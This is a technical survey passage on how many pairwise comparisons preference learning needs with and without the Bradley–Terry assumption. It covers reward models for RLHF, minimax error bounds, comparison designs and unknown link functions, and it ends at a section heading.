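# Sample complexity of preference learning without the Bradley–Terry model

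## Pairwise preferences, the Bradley–Terry model and what is being counted

Preference learning uses statistics and machine learning to infer what people like from their choices. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a judge sees two items and picks one. Psychologists and sports statisticians have worked with such data for about a century, and developers of language models now collect it in bulk because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The sample complexity of a preference-learning problem is the number of comparisons a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability.

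A typical preference record gives the learner only an annotator's choice between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second answer.

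To infer people's general preferences from many such bits, the learner must assume something about how the answers to different comparisons are related. The most common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which derives every preference probability from a single score per item. Much of the theory of sample complexity assumes this model. When it is partly or wholly false, the number of comparisons needed depends as much on what one is trying to learn as on what one still assumes.

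### The preference matrix and its models

For n items, the preference matrix is the table P whose entry P(i,j) is the probability that item i is preferred to item j, so P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1. An entry is 0.7 whether each judge picks i over j 70% of the time or seven judges in ten always pick i. The matrix has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, or 4,950 for 100 items.

A link function is an increasing function F that turns a real number into a preference probability, with F(t) = 1 − F(−t) so that the probabilities of the two possible outcomes sum to 1. The classical models give each item a score s(i) and set P(i,j) = F(s(i) − s(j)). In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equivalently, each item has a strength, the exponential of its score, and its probability of winning is its share of the two items' combined strength, so an item three times as strong as its opponent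 wins with probability 3/4. Thurstone's 1927 model uses the normal cumulative distribution function instead. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit the logistic version to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and its formalisation to Bradley and Terry in 1952.

Both models can be read as describing a judge who perceives each item's score plus an independent random error and picks the item with the larger sum. Normal errors give Thurstone's model, and errors from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, give Bradley–Terry. In both, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so n items have only n − 1 free numbers. For 100 items that is 99 numbers instead of the 4,950 needed to give each pair its own. This reduction is most of the model's appeal, but as Fang and colleagues point out, it also limits what the model can express.

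The application that concerns us most here is reward models for language models, which assign a number r(x,y) to a response y to a prompt x. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the Bradley–Terry version as the most common. In this version, developers take a language model, attach a small linear layer that outputs one number, and train it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded pairs. Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. The number of possible responses is practically unlimited, and the length d of the feature vector takes the role that n has for a fixed list of items. This length is also large, at 4,096 for the LLaMA 7B model and 12,288 for GPT-3.

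### Three assumptions in one formula

Bradley–Terry bundles together three claims that can fail separately.

The weakest assumption is that each item has one score, and that P(i,j) rises with the score of i and falls with the score of j. This alone implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that the items can be ranked so that a higher item beats any third item at least as often as a lower one does. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, states that this condition follows when choice probabilities reflect only positions on a one-dimensional scale. If A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.6, then A must beat C with probability at least 0.7, but the condition does not determine the exact value.

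The next claim is that only the difference between the two scores matters. Economists call such models Fechnerian; *Time will tell* (2018) traces them to a representation result by Gérard Debreu in 1958 and counts the logistic and normal versions as special cases. It takes four items to see what this claim adds. If s(1) − s(2) is larger than s(3) − s(4), then s(1) − s(3) is larger than s(2) − s(4). So anyone who prefers car 1 to car 2 more strongly than car 3 to car 4 must also prefer car 1 to car 3 more strongly than car 2 to car 4. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes a plausible buyer who violates this. The buyer always chooses a car that goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some noise. The buyer picks car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with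 probability 5/8, and car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, but always picks car 2 over car 4. The cars can still be ranked, but no set of scores and link function can reproduce these probabilities from score differences.

The last assumption is the logistic link, which makes odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.7, the odds of A beating C are (7/3)², a probability of 0.845. Thurstone's model gives 0.853, a difference that would be very hard to detect with realistic amounts of data. With 0.9 in place of 0.7, Bradley–Terry gives C a 1.2% chance of beating A and Thurstone gives about 0.5%, so the choice of link matters mainly for lopsided pairs.

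Pairs in which one option is almost always preferred cause a second difficulty, whatever the link function. The curvature constant κ is the smallest slope of the link function over the range of score differences that occur. For the logistic function, the slope is 0.25 at a difference of zero and under 0.007 at a difference of 5, so moving a score by 0.1 shifts the preference probability by about 2.5 percentage points near zero but by less than 0.1 points near 5. When κ is small, some comparisons have an almost certain outcome and so carry little information about the scores.

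### What there is to learn

A count of comparisons means little until one has said what they are for, and the literature has at least half a dozen targets.

The most complete target to estimate is the matrix P of pairwise preference probabilities. Shah and colleagues measure the error in estimating P by the squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities, averaged over all entries. A bookmaker needs these probabilities, but someone drawing up a league table needs only a ranking. A ranking contains less information than P, but whether it takes fewer comparisons to learn depends on how close neighbouring items are. Such a ranking also may not exist.

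Often only the best item matters, but "best" has competing definitions. The Borda score of an item is the probability that it beats an opponent drawn uniformly from the other items, and the Borda winner is the item with the highest score. A Condorcet winner beats each other item with probability above one half. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the two winners differ. Item c beats every other item with probability 0.51, so it is the Condorcet winner. Item b beats c with probability 0.49 and everything else with certainty. With ten items, b has a Borda score of 0.94 and c has 0.51. The paper describes b as clearly the better choice, and for something like a T-shirt design it is hard to disagree. The Borda winner is also easier to identify here. Confirming that c is the Condorcet winner requires distinguishing 0.51 from 0.5, which takes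 on the order of ten thousand comparisons per opponent, while b stands out after a handful.

A Borda winner always exists, up to ties, but a Condorcet winner may not. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) proposed a substitute that always exists, the von Neumann winner, which is a probability distribution over items that beats or ties every item on average. Their existence proof treats P as the payoff table of a game in which two players each name an item and i beats j with probability P(i,j). The game is symmetric, so neither player has an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a randomised strategy that wins at least half the time against any other. If both players use such a strategy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone. If a Condorcet winner exists, the von Neumann winner is unique and puts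 all its probability on that item.

For language models the targets are usually a reward function or a policy. The reward function is the scores themselves, which comparisons can reveal only up to an added constant. A true reward function exists only if the preferences really come from scores. A policy gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. In the standard recipe the developer looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. A reward function can be badly wrong about responses that no sensible policy would produce and still lead to a good policy. A small error in the reward can also become a larger error in the policy.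 With β = 10, misjudging a reward gap by 0.1 changes the relative odds of two responses by a factor of 2.7. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) therefore insist in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the reward model matters only through the policy it induces. Without a true reward function, one can still judge a policy by how often its responses beat those of other policies.

### Choosing the pairs and reading the rates

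In the passive setting, someone fixes the pairs before seeing any outcomes. Shah and colleagues mostly study the simplest case, in which every pair is compared once. Real datasets are less complete, so it matters which pairs are compared. If no comparison connects two groups of items, even infinite data within each group cannot show how one group ranks relative to the other. Coverage is how well the compared pairs represent the comparisons that determine the final answer. For policies, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) expresses coverage through the ratio of the probability that a policy produces a response to the probability that the response appears in the data. A large ratio means that the policy relies on responses that annotators rarely saw.

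In the adaptive setting, the learner chooses each pair based on earlier outcomes and can stop comparing items that are clearly out of contention. Dudík and colleagues distinguish two ways to evaluate such a learner. It may explore for a fixed number of rounds and be judged only on its final choice, or it may be judged on every choice along the way. The second measure is regret, the total shortfall of the learner's choices over all rounds, so a regret bound measures a different quantity from a count of comparisons.

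It also matters what a paper or dataset counts as a single comparison. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments take a majority vote among annotators and keep only the winner. Each label then requires several judgements, and the vote changes the matrix of preference probabilities behind the labels. An option that 70% of annotators prefer wins the vote with a probability that approaches 100% as the panel grows.

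Estimating one preference probability from m independent comparisons gives a standard error of at most 0.5/√m. An error of 0.05 therefore takes about 100 comparisons, and halving the error takes four times as many. Estimating the probabilities for all 4,950 pairs of 100 items separately, each with an error of 0.05, would take about 495,000 comparisons. Structure that relates the pairs helps because a comparison of one pair then gives information about others.

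Theorists usually state the benefit as a minimax rate. For a class of preference matrices, such as all those that Bradley–Terry allows, an estimator's worst-case error is its largest expected error on any matrix in the class. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve, and the minimax rate is how fast this error falls as data accumulate. To prove a rate, theorists show that some estimator achieves it and that some matrices in the class are too alike for any estimator to distinguish. A rate normally leaves out constant factors and doesn't establish whether anyone can compute the estimator in reasonable time. It also describes the hardest case, so a particular dataset may be much easier. Dropping an assumption enlarges the class, so the minimax error for a given target can only stay the same or rise, though the increase is sometimes surprisingly small.

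### A cycle of three

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. Groups of people can produce such patterns even when every member is consistent. If a third of the judges rank the items A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, each step of the cycle has a majority of two thirds. (That is the limit for judges with fixed rankings, since any ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps. At 0.7 at least some individual judgements must be inconsistent too.)

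Now fit Bradley–Terry to unlimited data in which each pair appears equally often. Halpern and colleagues give the condition that the best fit has to satisfy: each item's average predicted win probability must equal its actual one. Every item here wins 0.7 of its matches against one opponent and 0.3 against the other, an average of 0.5. Equal scores meet the condition, and because the loss is convex and only score differences matter, nothing else does. The fitted model therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair. It is wrong by 0.2 each time, and no amount of data removes the error. (With unequal sampling the fitted scores move apart, though the true preferences have not changed.)

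Changing the link function does not fix the poor fit. Any model with one score per item must rank the three items, and any ranking contradicts at least one preference in the cycle. The model's predicted probability for that pair is on the wrong side of one half, so it is off by at least 0.2. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) bases its impossibility result for reward models on cycles of this kind.

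The same matrix has no Condorcet winner. All three Borda scores are 0.5, so the options tie for Borda winner, a case that Jamieson and colleagues exclude by assuming a unique winner. The von Neumann winner is the uniform mixture, which wins against A with probability (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5, counting a match of A with itself as a coin toss. The sum is the same for B and C. Any other mixture wins less than half the time against at least one option. For example, a mixture that plays A with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.3 each wins only 48% of the time against C.

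A prediction error of 0.2 can affect a policy more than its size suggests. Because the fitted rewards are equal, training leaves the policy at the reference model. If the reference model answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a policy that always answers C beats it with probability 0.64. The comparisons contain the information needed to find this better policy, but the Bradley–Terry fit discards it.

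### Taking the assumptions away

The three assumptions can be dropped in a natural order. The benchmark setting keeps all three and also assumes that the reward is linear in known features. Without the logistic shape, preference probabilities still depend on score differences, but through an unknown link function. Dropping the dependence on differences as well leaves only a common ranking, in the form of strong stochastic transitivity. Without a common ranking, preferences can form cycles, but every item still has a Borda score, and a learner who can choose which pairs to compare can search directly for the item with the highest score.

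Low-rank preference models also allow cycles while keeping some structure. They apply a link function to the entries of a skew-symmetric matrix (one equal to minus its transpose) and require that matrix to have low rank. The most general model assumes only that P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1, and the von Neumann winner becomes the natural target. Misspecification is a separate case, where the true probabilities lie outside the family being fitted. The learner still fits Bradley–Terry, and the analysis must establish what the fitted scores mean.

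## The benchmark: learning a linear reward under Bradley–Terry

In the benchmark, the reward is r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a known list of d features of prompt x and response y, and θ is an unknown list of d weights. In a language model, φ is typically the network's output just before its last layer. The learner has to estimate θ, or at least the reward differences that θ implies. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how accurately the usual estimator recovers θ from m comparisons collected in advance.

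### The estimator and its error

For comparison i, let z_i be the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second, and let o_i be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Bradley–Terry gives o_i = 1 the probability σ(θ·z_i). If the annotators' answers are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of m such terms. The maximum-likelihood estimator θ̂ is the θ that makes this product largest, which is also the θ that minimises

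ℓ(θ) = −(1/m) Σ [o_i log σ(θ·z_i) + (1 − o_i) log(1 − σ(θ·z_i))].

This is the standard reward-model loss in different notation. Its gradient is −(1/m) Σ (o_i − σ(θ·z_i)) z_i, so a gradient descent step moves θ along each z_i in proportion to the gap between the outcome and its predicted probability. Its matrix of second derivatives is (1/m) Σ σ′(θ·z_i) z_i z_iᵀ. Since σ′ is always positive, the loss is convex and every local minimum is global.

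Zhu and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than L and that the true weight vector θ* is no longer than B. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ))/(κ²m) + λB²],

where C is a universal constant whose value they do not give. The norm on the left comes from the matrix Σ + λI, where Σ = (1/m) Σ z_i z_iᵀ. With λ = 0, it is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. A small positive λ deals with directions in feature space that no comparison touches, where the learner knows only that θ* is no longer than B.

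The curvature constant κ is the logistic slope at the largest possible reward difference, 2LB, so κ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). (The lemma as printed has LB in place of 2LB. The proof gives 2LB, because two vectors of length L can differ by a vector of length 2L.)

Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/(κ²ε²) comparisons. Doubling the number of features d roughly doubles the number of comparisons. Reducing the failure probability δ adds relatively few, because log(1/δ) is added to d and is only about 14 even when δ is one in a million.

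In the easiest case, where every comparison is close to even, standard large-sample theory gives a missing constant of about 4, so the mean squared error is about 4d/m. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, reducing the typical error in a reward difference to 0.1 takes about 1.6 million comparisons, and reducing it to 0.5 takes about 66,000. The real requirement may be lower because, as Zhu and colleagues note, the features of meaningful text usually lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

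The result assumes fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network. When the reward is not linear in its parameters, Zhu and colleagues' bound has an extra term that does not shrink as m grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

### Where the proof uses the link

The proof compares two effects on the loss of moving from θ* to θ̂. Sampling noise can lower the loss, but its curvature raises it, and a longer move raises it more.

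The loss's curvature comes from the link's slope. Every σ′(θ·z_i) is at least κ, so the matrix of second derivatives is at least κΣ. Moving a distance ‖Δ‖ from θ* therefore changes the loss by at least (κ/2)‖Δ‖² plus the first-order term from the gradient at θ*.

With m comparisons, the gradient at θ* is an average of terms (o_i − σ(θ*·z_i)) z_i, which would be zero with unlimited data. Each residual o_i − σ(θ*·z_i) has mean zero because the learner fits the same link that generated the data, and its size is at most 1 because it is the difference between an outcome and a probability. Each of the d directions in feature space therefore contributes at most 1/m to the expected squared size of the gradient, measured in units that match Σ, so the total is at most d/m. A concentration inequality adds the log(1/δ) term.

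The remaining algebra holds for any link. Since θ̂ minimises the loss, the curvature term (κ/2)‖Δ‖² cannot exceed the noise term, which is at most the norm of the gradient times ‖Δ‖. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ gives an error of order (1/κ)√(d/m).

The same bound holds for any known link F whose slope stays above a positive constant, with κ now the smallest slope of F, if the loss is chosen to have gradient −(1/m) Σ (o_i − F(θ·z_i)) z_i. The residuals still have mean zero and size at most 1, and the Hessian is still at least κΣ. For the logistic link, this loss is the negative log-likelihood. For Thurstone's normal link, minimizing it gives a slightly different estimator from maximum likelihood, with the same dependence on d and m. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions of this kind as standard, and its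 version even covers the linear link 1/2 + t. The learner must know F, because otherwise the residuals may not have mean zero.

Maximum likelihood under Thurstone's model also achieves this rate. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) study n items with one score each, which is the linear model with one feature per item and d = n. They require the second derivative of −log F to stay above a positive constant over the relevant range, which holds for both the logistic and the normal link. The squared error over the compared pairs is then of order d/m, and they prove that no estimator has a better worst-case rate. Judges who reported score differences as numbers with Gaussian noise would give the same rate, so reducing each judgement to a single bit increases the error by only a constant factor.

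That constant does depend on the link. For the logistic function, the general high-probability bound of Shah and colleagues on the squared error has a factor of 1/(16κ⁴), compared with 1/κ² in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from a cancellation in the logistic log-likelihood that leaves residuals no larger than 1 in the gradient, whereas the general argument must allow for larger residuals.

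### Which pairs annotators compare

Some items' scores can be inaccurate even when the average error over the compared pairs is small. Shah and colleagues represent the items as a graph, with a line between any two items that annotators compare. The total squared error over all n scores depends on how well connected this graph is. At best, it is of order n²/m, or n/m per item. Annotators can achieve this rate by comparing every pair equally often, or by comparing every item with one central item (a star). If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a fixed sequence (a path), the total error is at least of order n³/m.

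The path does badly because errors accumulate along it. To compare the two ends, the learner must add up n − 1 estimated steps, each based on only m/(n − 1) comparisons. For 100 items of nearly equal quality, the large-sample formula gives these requirements for a typical error of 0.1 per score:

| Comparison design | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| All 4,950 pairs equally often | about 20,000 |
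| Star | about 39,000 |
| Path | about 660,000 |

Shah and colleagues also tested the effect on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each experiment, they randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one of five designs and asked them to compare the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities. The relative errors generally matched the theory, with the lowest error under the complete design and the highest under the path. Shah and colleagues warn that real data can depart from the predictions when the model is wrong.

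These designs assume that all comparisons are about equally informative. A star works poorly if its central item loses to nearly every other item, and a path looks better if neighbouring items are close in quality while distant ones differ widely.

### From a reward to a policy

A developer with a fixed dataset usually wants a policy more than the weights. Zhu and colleagues judge a policy by its shortfall, the best policy's average true reward minus the learned policy's. They show that the obvious method, choosing the response with the highest estimated reward, can fail no matter how large the dataset is.

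Their example has one prompt and four responses:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| y₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| y₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| y₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons in the dataset are between y₁ and y₂, and the remaining one is between y₂ and y₃. Only the comparison of y₂ with y₃ gives evidence about the first feature, whose true weight is −1. The annotator prefers y₂ with probability 0.27, and the estimated weight is then positive. In that case the learner picks y₁ or y₂, whose reward is at least 1 lower than that of y₄. More comparisons of y₁ with y₂ cannot correct the mistake, because both responses have the same first feature, so the expected shortfall stays above 0.1 for every m.

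The remedy is to choose the policy pessimistically. The error bound defines a set of weight vectors consistent with the data. For each policy, the learner computes the average reward under the least favourable vector in this set, then picks the policy with the highest such average. This worst-case average equals the estimated reward minus a penalty for uncertainty. In the example, the penalty is large for y₁ and y₂ because their value depends on the poorly known first weight, unlike that of y₃ and y₄.

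With high probability the true weights are in the set, so the pessimistic value of the chosen policy is no higher than its true value. It is also at least as high as the pessimistic value of the best policy, since the learner picked the maximum. The shortfall therefore cannot exceed the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy. This gives

shortfall ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ))/(κ²m) + λB²] × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄* − v)‖,

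where φ̄* is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses. The vector v is any fixed reference point, such as the features of a common response, and the learner can choose it because comparisons reveal only differences.

The last factor measures coverage. It is small when the dataset contains many comparisons along the direction from v to φ̄*, and large when there are few. In the example it is close to 1, since the difference between y₄ and y₃ lies in the same direction as the frequently observed difference between y₁ and y₂. The condition that this factor be bounded is called single-policy coverage, because the data need to cover only the best policy and may contain almost no information about bad ones. Any other policy can replace the best one as the benchmark, so the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. What the data must cover changes when there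 is no scalar reward.

Zhu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. If the coverage factor can be as large as Λ, no method can guarantee a shortfall below order Λ√(d/m). Doubling Λ, which means poorer coverage, therefore requires four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. They see their result as a justification for the penalties used in training InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, to keep the policy close to the original model, where the data are informative.

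### Lopsided pairs and the range of rewards

The remaining quantity in these bounds is κ, and it can outweigh everything else. The logistic slope equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins:

| Win probability | Reward difference | Slope | Comparisons relative to even odds, large samples | Comparisons relative to even odds, in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
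| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 25 | 640 |
| 0.99995 | 10 | 0.000045 | 5,500 | 30 million |

The last two columns assume that every pair is equally lopsided. They differ because the proof bounds each squared residual by 1, although its average is only p(1 − p). Large-sample theory uses the true average, so the required number of comparisons grows as 1/κ rather than 1/κ². The bound is also loose for a dataset with only a few lopsided pairs, because it applies the smallest slope to every pair.

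Both columns grow exponentially with the range of rewards. If the largest reward difference is R, then κ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), which is about e^(−R) once R is more than a few units. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows like e^R in large samples and like e^(2R) in the bound. Thurstone's link has the same problem. At a win probability of 0.99995, its slope is only about 0.00019, roughly four times the logistic slope.

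No estimator can avoid this if the goal is to learn the reward difference between two given responses. At a difference of 10, the weaker response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the stronger response will almost certainly win all of 1,000 comparisons. That result is just as consistent with a difference of 12 or 100. Shah and colleagues note that the worst-case error grows without limit if the scores can be arbitrarily large.

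A learner that only needs a good policy, and can choose what to compare, can avoid this problem by comparing the responses it is trying to improve with others that are nearly as good. Suppose a weak response has reward 0, a good one 8 and the best one 10. The good and best responses beat the weak one with probabilities 0.99966 and 0.99995, and telling these probabilities apart takes a huge number of comparisons. Compared directly, the best response beats the good one 88% of the time, so far fewer comparisons are needed to tell which is better.

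In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) turn this into an algorithm, SE-POPO, for the online setting, where annotators judge new responses during training. The algorithm runs in about R stages. Each stage compares responses from the policy in training with responses from a fixed opponent policy, and favours policies that could plausibly have a high win rate against that opponent. The policy learned in one stage becomes the opponent in the next.

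Even if an early opponent is weak, beating it reliably requires a reward higher by some constant amount, so each stage makes progress. Once the opponent is good enough that the new responses exceed its reward by at most 1, the slope is no longer a problem. Chen and colleagues show that a response's shortfall in reward is then at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability.

The algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of dR⁷/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. According to Chen and colleagues, all earlier bounds for online learning under Bradley–Terry were exponential in R, and earlier researchers had conjectured that this might be unavoidable. The improvement is mainly one of principle, because R⁷ is larger than e^R at moderate values of R. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is ten million at R = 10, while e^R is about 22,000, and R⁷ stays larger until R passes about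 21. The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d features of the prompt and the pair of responses. This differs from assuming a linear reward, and d counts different features, although Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general models.

Their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in which a reward model replaced the annotators, illustrate the disadvantage of weak opponents more directly. They trained one version on pairs drawn from the current policy and another on pairs with one response from the initial model. After two rounds, both beat the initial model about 87% of the time, but the first had a higher average reward (−3.35 against −4.09). The full algorithm had a small advantage after three rounds, winning 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 73.0% for the best earlier exploration method and 72.4% for a method without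 deliberate exploration.

### What only the logistic link provides

The logistic link has three special properties, none of which changes the dependence on d and m.

The first is that win counts are sufficient statistics, meaning that they contain everything the data can reveal about the scores. If item i wins w(i) of its comparisons, and annotators compare i and j a total of m(i,j) times, the log-likelihood is

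Σ w(i)s(i) − Σ m(i,j) log(e^(s(i)) + e^(s(j))),

where the second sum runs over pairs. The outcomes enter only through the totals w(i), so 100 items need only 100 totals, however many comparisons there are. In a full round robin, a win over the strongest item counts exactly as much as a win over the weakest. With another link the learner generally has to keep the share of wins for each pair, up to 4,950 numbers, which is the form of data that *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) uses. Thurstone's likelihood also weights outcomes unequally, giving a residual at a score difference of 3 about twice the weight of one at even odds. The sufficiency of win counts mainly saves storage and computation. The equal weighting behind it also simplifies the constant in the error bound, as the comparison of 1/κ² with 1/(16κ⁴) showed.

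The logistic link also makes odds multiply along a chain, so the odds between two items come out the same whichever third item is used to compute them. If i has odds of 6 to 1 against k, and j has odds of 2 to 1 against k, then i has odds of 3 to 1 against j. Thurstone's model has no such rule, though the difference is small unless one item in a pair is strongly favored.

For pairwise data, this property affects only how the model extrapolates. It becomes useful when annotators rank K responses at once, because the probability of a ranking is then a simple product. The annotator repeatedly picks the best remaining response, each time with probability equal to that response's share of the total strength of the responses that remain. With normal errors, the probability is a multidimensional integral, which is harder to compute. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs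 and fitted Bradley–Terry to those. Zhu and colleagues show that both this method and the full ranking likelihood achieve the usual rate for fixed K, but that the full likelihood has a smaller variance in large samples, so using it can improve the constant.

Finally, the logistic link allows the learner to find the scores without maximising a likelihood. In *Rank Centrality* (2012), Negahban and colleagues do this with a random walk between items. From item i, the walker moves to a compared item j with probability proportional to the share of comparisons that j won against i, and otherwise stays put. If j is three times as strong as i, a walker at i is three times as likely to move to j as a walker at j is to move to i. In the long run the walker spends three times as long at j as at i, and under Bradley–Terry these ratios are consistent across all pairs. The share of time spent at each item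 is therefore proportional to its strength, and a computer can find it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix. Other links do not generally give consistent ratios, so the method no longer recovers their scores. The logistic link makes the computation easier here but does not improve the rate. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) shows that the random walk and a regularised maximum-likelihood fit are both optimal for identifying the K best items.

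## A scalar reward with an unknown link function

The benchmark rate holds for any well-behaved link if the learner knows which link generated the data. Suppose each response still has one reward and P(i,j) = F(s(i) − s(j)), but the learner does not know the link F. The learner can then infer from a preference probability of 0.73 which response is better, but not by how much.

### What comparisons can identify

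Even unlimited comparisons give the learner only the preference matrix, so it cannot tell apart two sets of scores, s and s′, that produce the same matrix through different links. Because both links are increasing, a pair with a larger score gap under s also has a larger gap under s′. Therefore s′(i) − s′(j) = g(s(i) − s(j)) for every pair, for some increasing function g.

A third item restricts g. Under both s and s′, the gap between i and k is the gap between i and j plus the gap between j and k, so g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v) for any two adjoining gaps u and v. This is Cauchy's functional equation. If the gaps take every value in an interval around zero, its only increasing solutions are g(t) = at with a > 0, so s′ equals as + b for some constant b. The comparisons can't determine a, because doubling every score and replacing F(t) with F(t/2) changes no probability. They therefore determine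 the scores up to shift and scale, and the link up to a rescaling of its argument.

Two pairs with the same win probability have the same reward gap, so the learner can measure a large gap by adding up small equal ones. This requires items with rewards in between, whereas under Bradley–Terry the win probability of a single pair is enough to calculate its gap.

With only a few responses, comparisons determine much less about the rewards. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 3. Under the logistic link, the middle response beats the worst with probability 0.73, the best beats the middle with probability 0.88, and the best beats the worst with probability 0.95. Rewards of 0, 1 and 100 fit these probabilities equally well, with a link that equals 0.73 at 1, 0.88 at 99 and 0.95 at 100. The comparisons show only that the middle response is closer in reward to the worst than to the best.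 For any finite list of responses, they determine only how the reward gaps rank by size, including ties. Adding a fourth response with reward 2 would determine the spacing in this example, because each response would then beat the next one down with probability 0.73, so all three gaps must be equal.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves a version of the continuum result for language models. A prompt can have as few as three responses, because all prompts share one link and different prompts can supply different gaps. The comparisons then determine the reward up to one common scale and a separate shift for each prompt. The theorem requires gaps of every size within the range, each adjoining arbitrarily small ones, which a real dataset can only approximate.

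### An unknown scale is an unknown β

Neither the shift nor the scale matters much to a developer who wants a policy. In symbols, the policy that the standard recipe produces, known as the KL-regularised policy, is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. (Dividing by β, as Kallus does, makes β the strength of the penalty, the inverse of the β used earlier.) Adding a constant b(x) to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a has the same effect as replacing β with β/a. A learner who doesn't know the scale of the reward therefore doesn't know which β to use, and has no other problem.

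Developers usually tune β anyway. Kallus sets it using a KL budget, a limit on the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model. Divergence falls as β rises, so the learner can search for the β that just meets the budget, using only prompts and the two models' probabilities. With k held-out prompts, this calibration adds an error of order √(log k/k) to the policy and needs no further comparisons. However, comparisons with an unknown link cannot provide a particular trade-off between reward and divergence, such as one unit of KL for each unit of true reward.

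### Where a correct order is enough

Requiring the learned reward only to rank responses correctly is weaker than requiring it to match the true reward up to shift and scale. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call this weaker property order consistency and argue that it is all a reward model needs, since the model's purpose is to identify good responses at inference time. Any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves this order, so they conclude that Bradley–Terry is sufficient but not necessary, and propose training an ordinary binary classifier instead. They compared the two in more than 12,000 runs covering six base models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise, and report that the classifier is an effective and more flexible alternative.

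Their argument is correct for best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates several responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An increasing transformation never changes which score is highest.

It fails for the KL-regularised policy, which depends on the sizes of the gaps. Suppose the reference model gives the three responses above equal probability, and the KL budget is 0.2. Solving for β in each case gives the following:

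| What the learner knows | Probability of the middle response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards up to shift and scale | 23% | 2.13 |
| Order of the gaps | 18% to 27% | at least 2.11 |
| Order of the responses | 18% to 46% | at least 1.86 |

The reference model's average reward is 1.33. A learner given only the order might score the middle response almost as high as the best one, and would then lose about a third of the possible improvement. Also ranking the gaps between rewards removes nearly all of this loss, even though the rewards are still far from identified with only three items. The comparison data already contain information about the gaps in how often each response wins, but a learner that aims only for a correct order discards this information.

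Errors of this kind also affect how much the policy changes on one prompt relative to another. If the true reward gap between two responses is three times as large on one prompt as on another, the best policy under a KL constraint shifts their log-odds three times as far there. A reward that only ranks the responses correctly can lead to a policy with the same total KL divergence but larger shifts on the wrong prompts.

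### Fitting the policy and the link together

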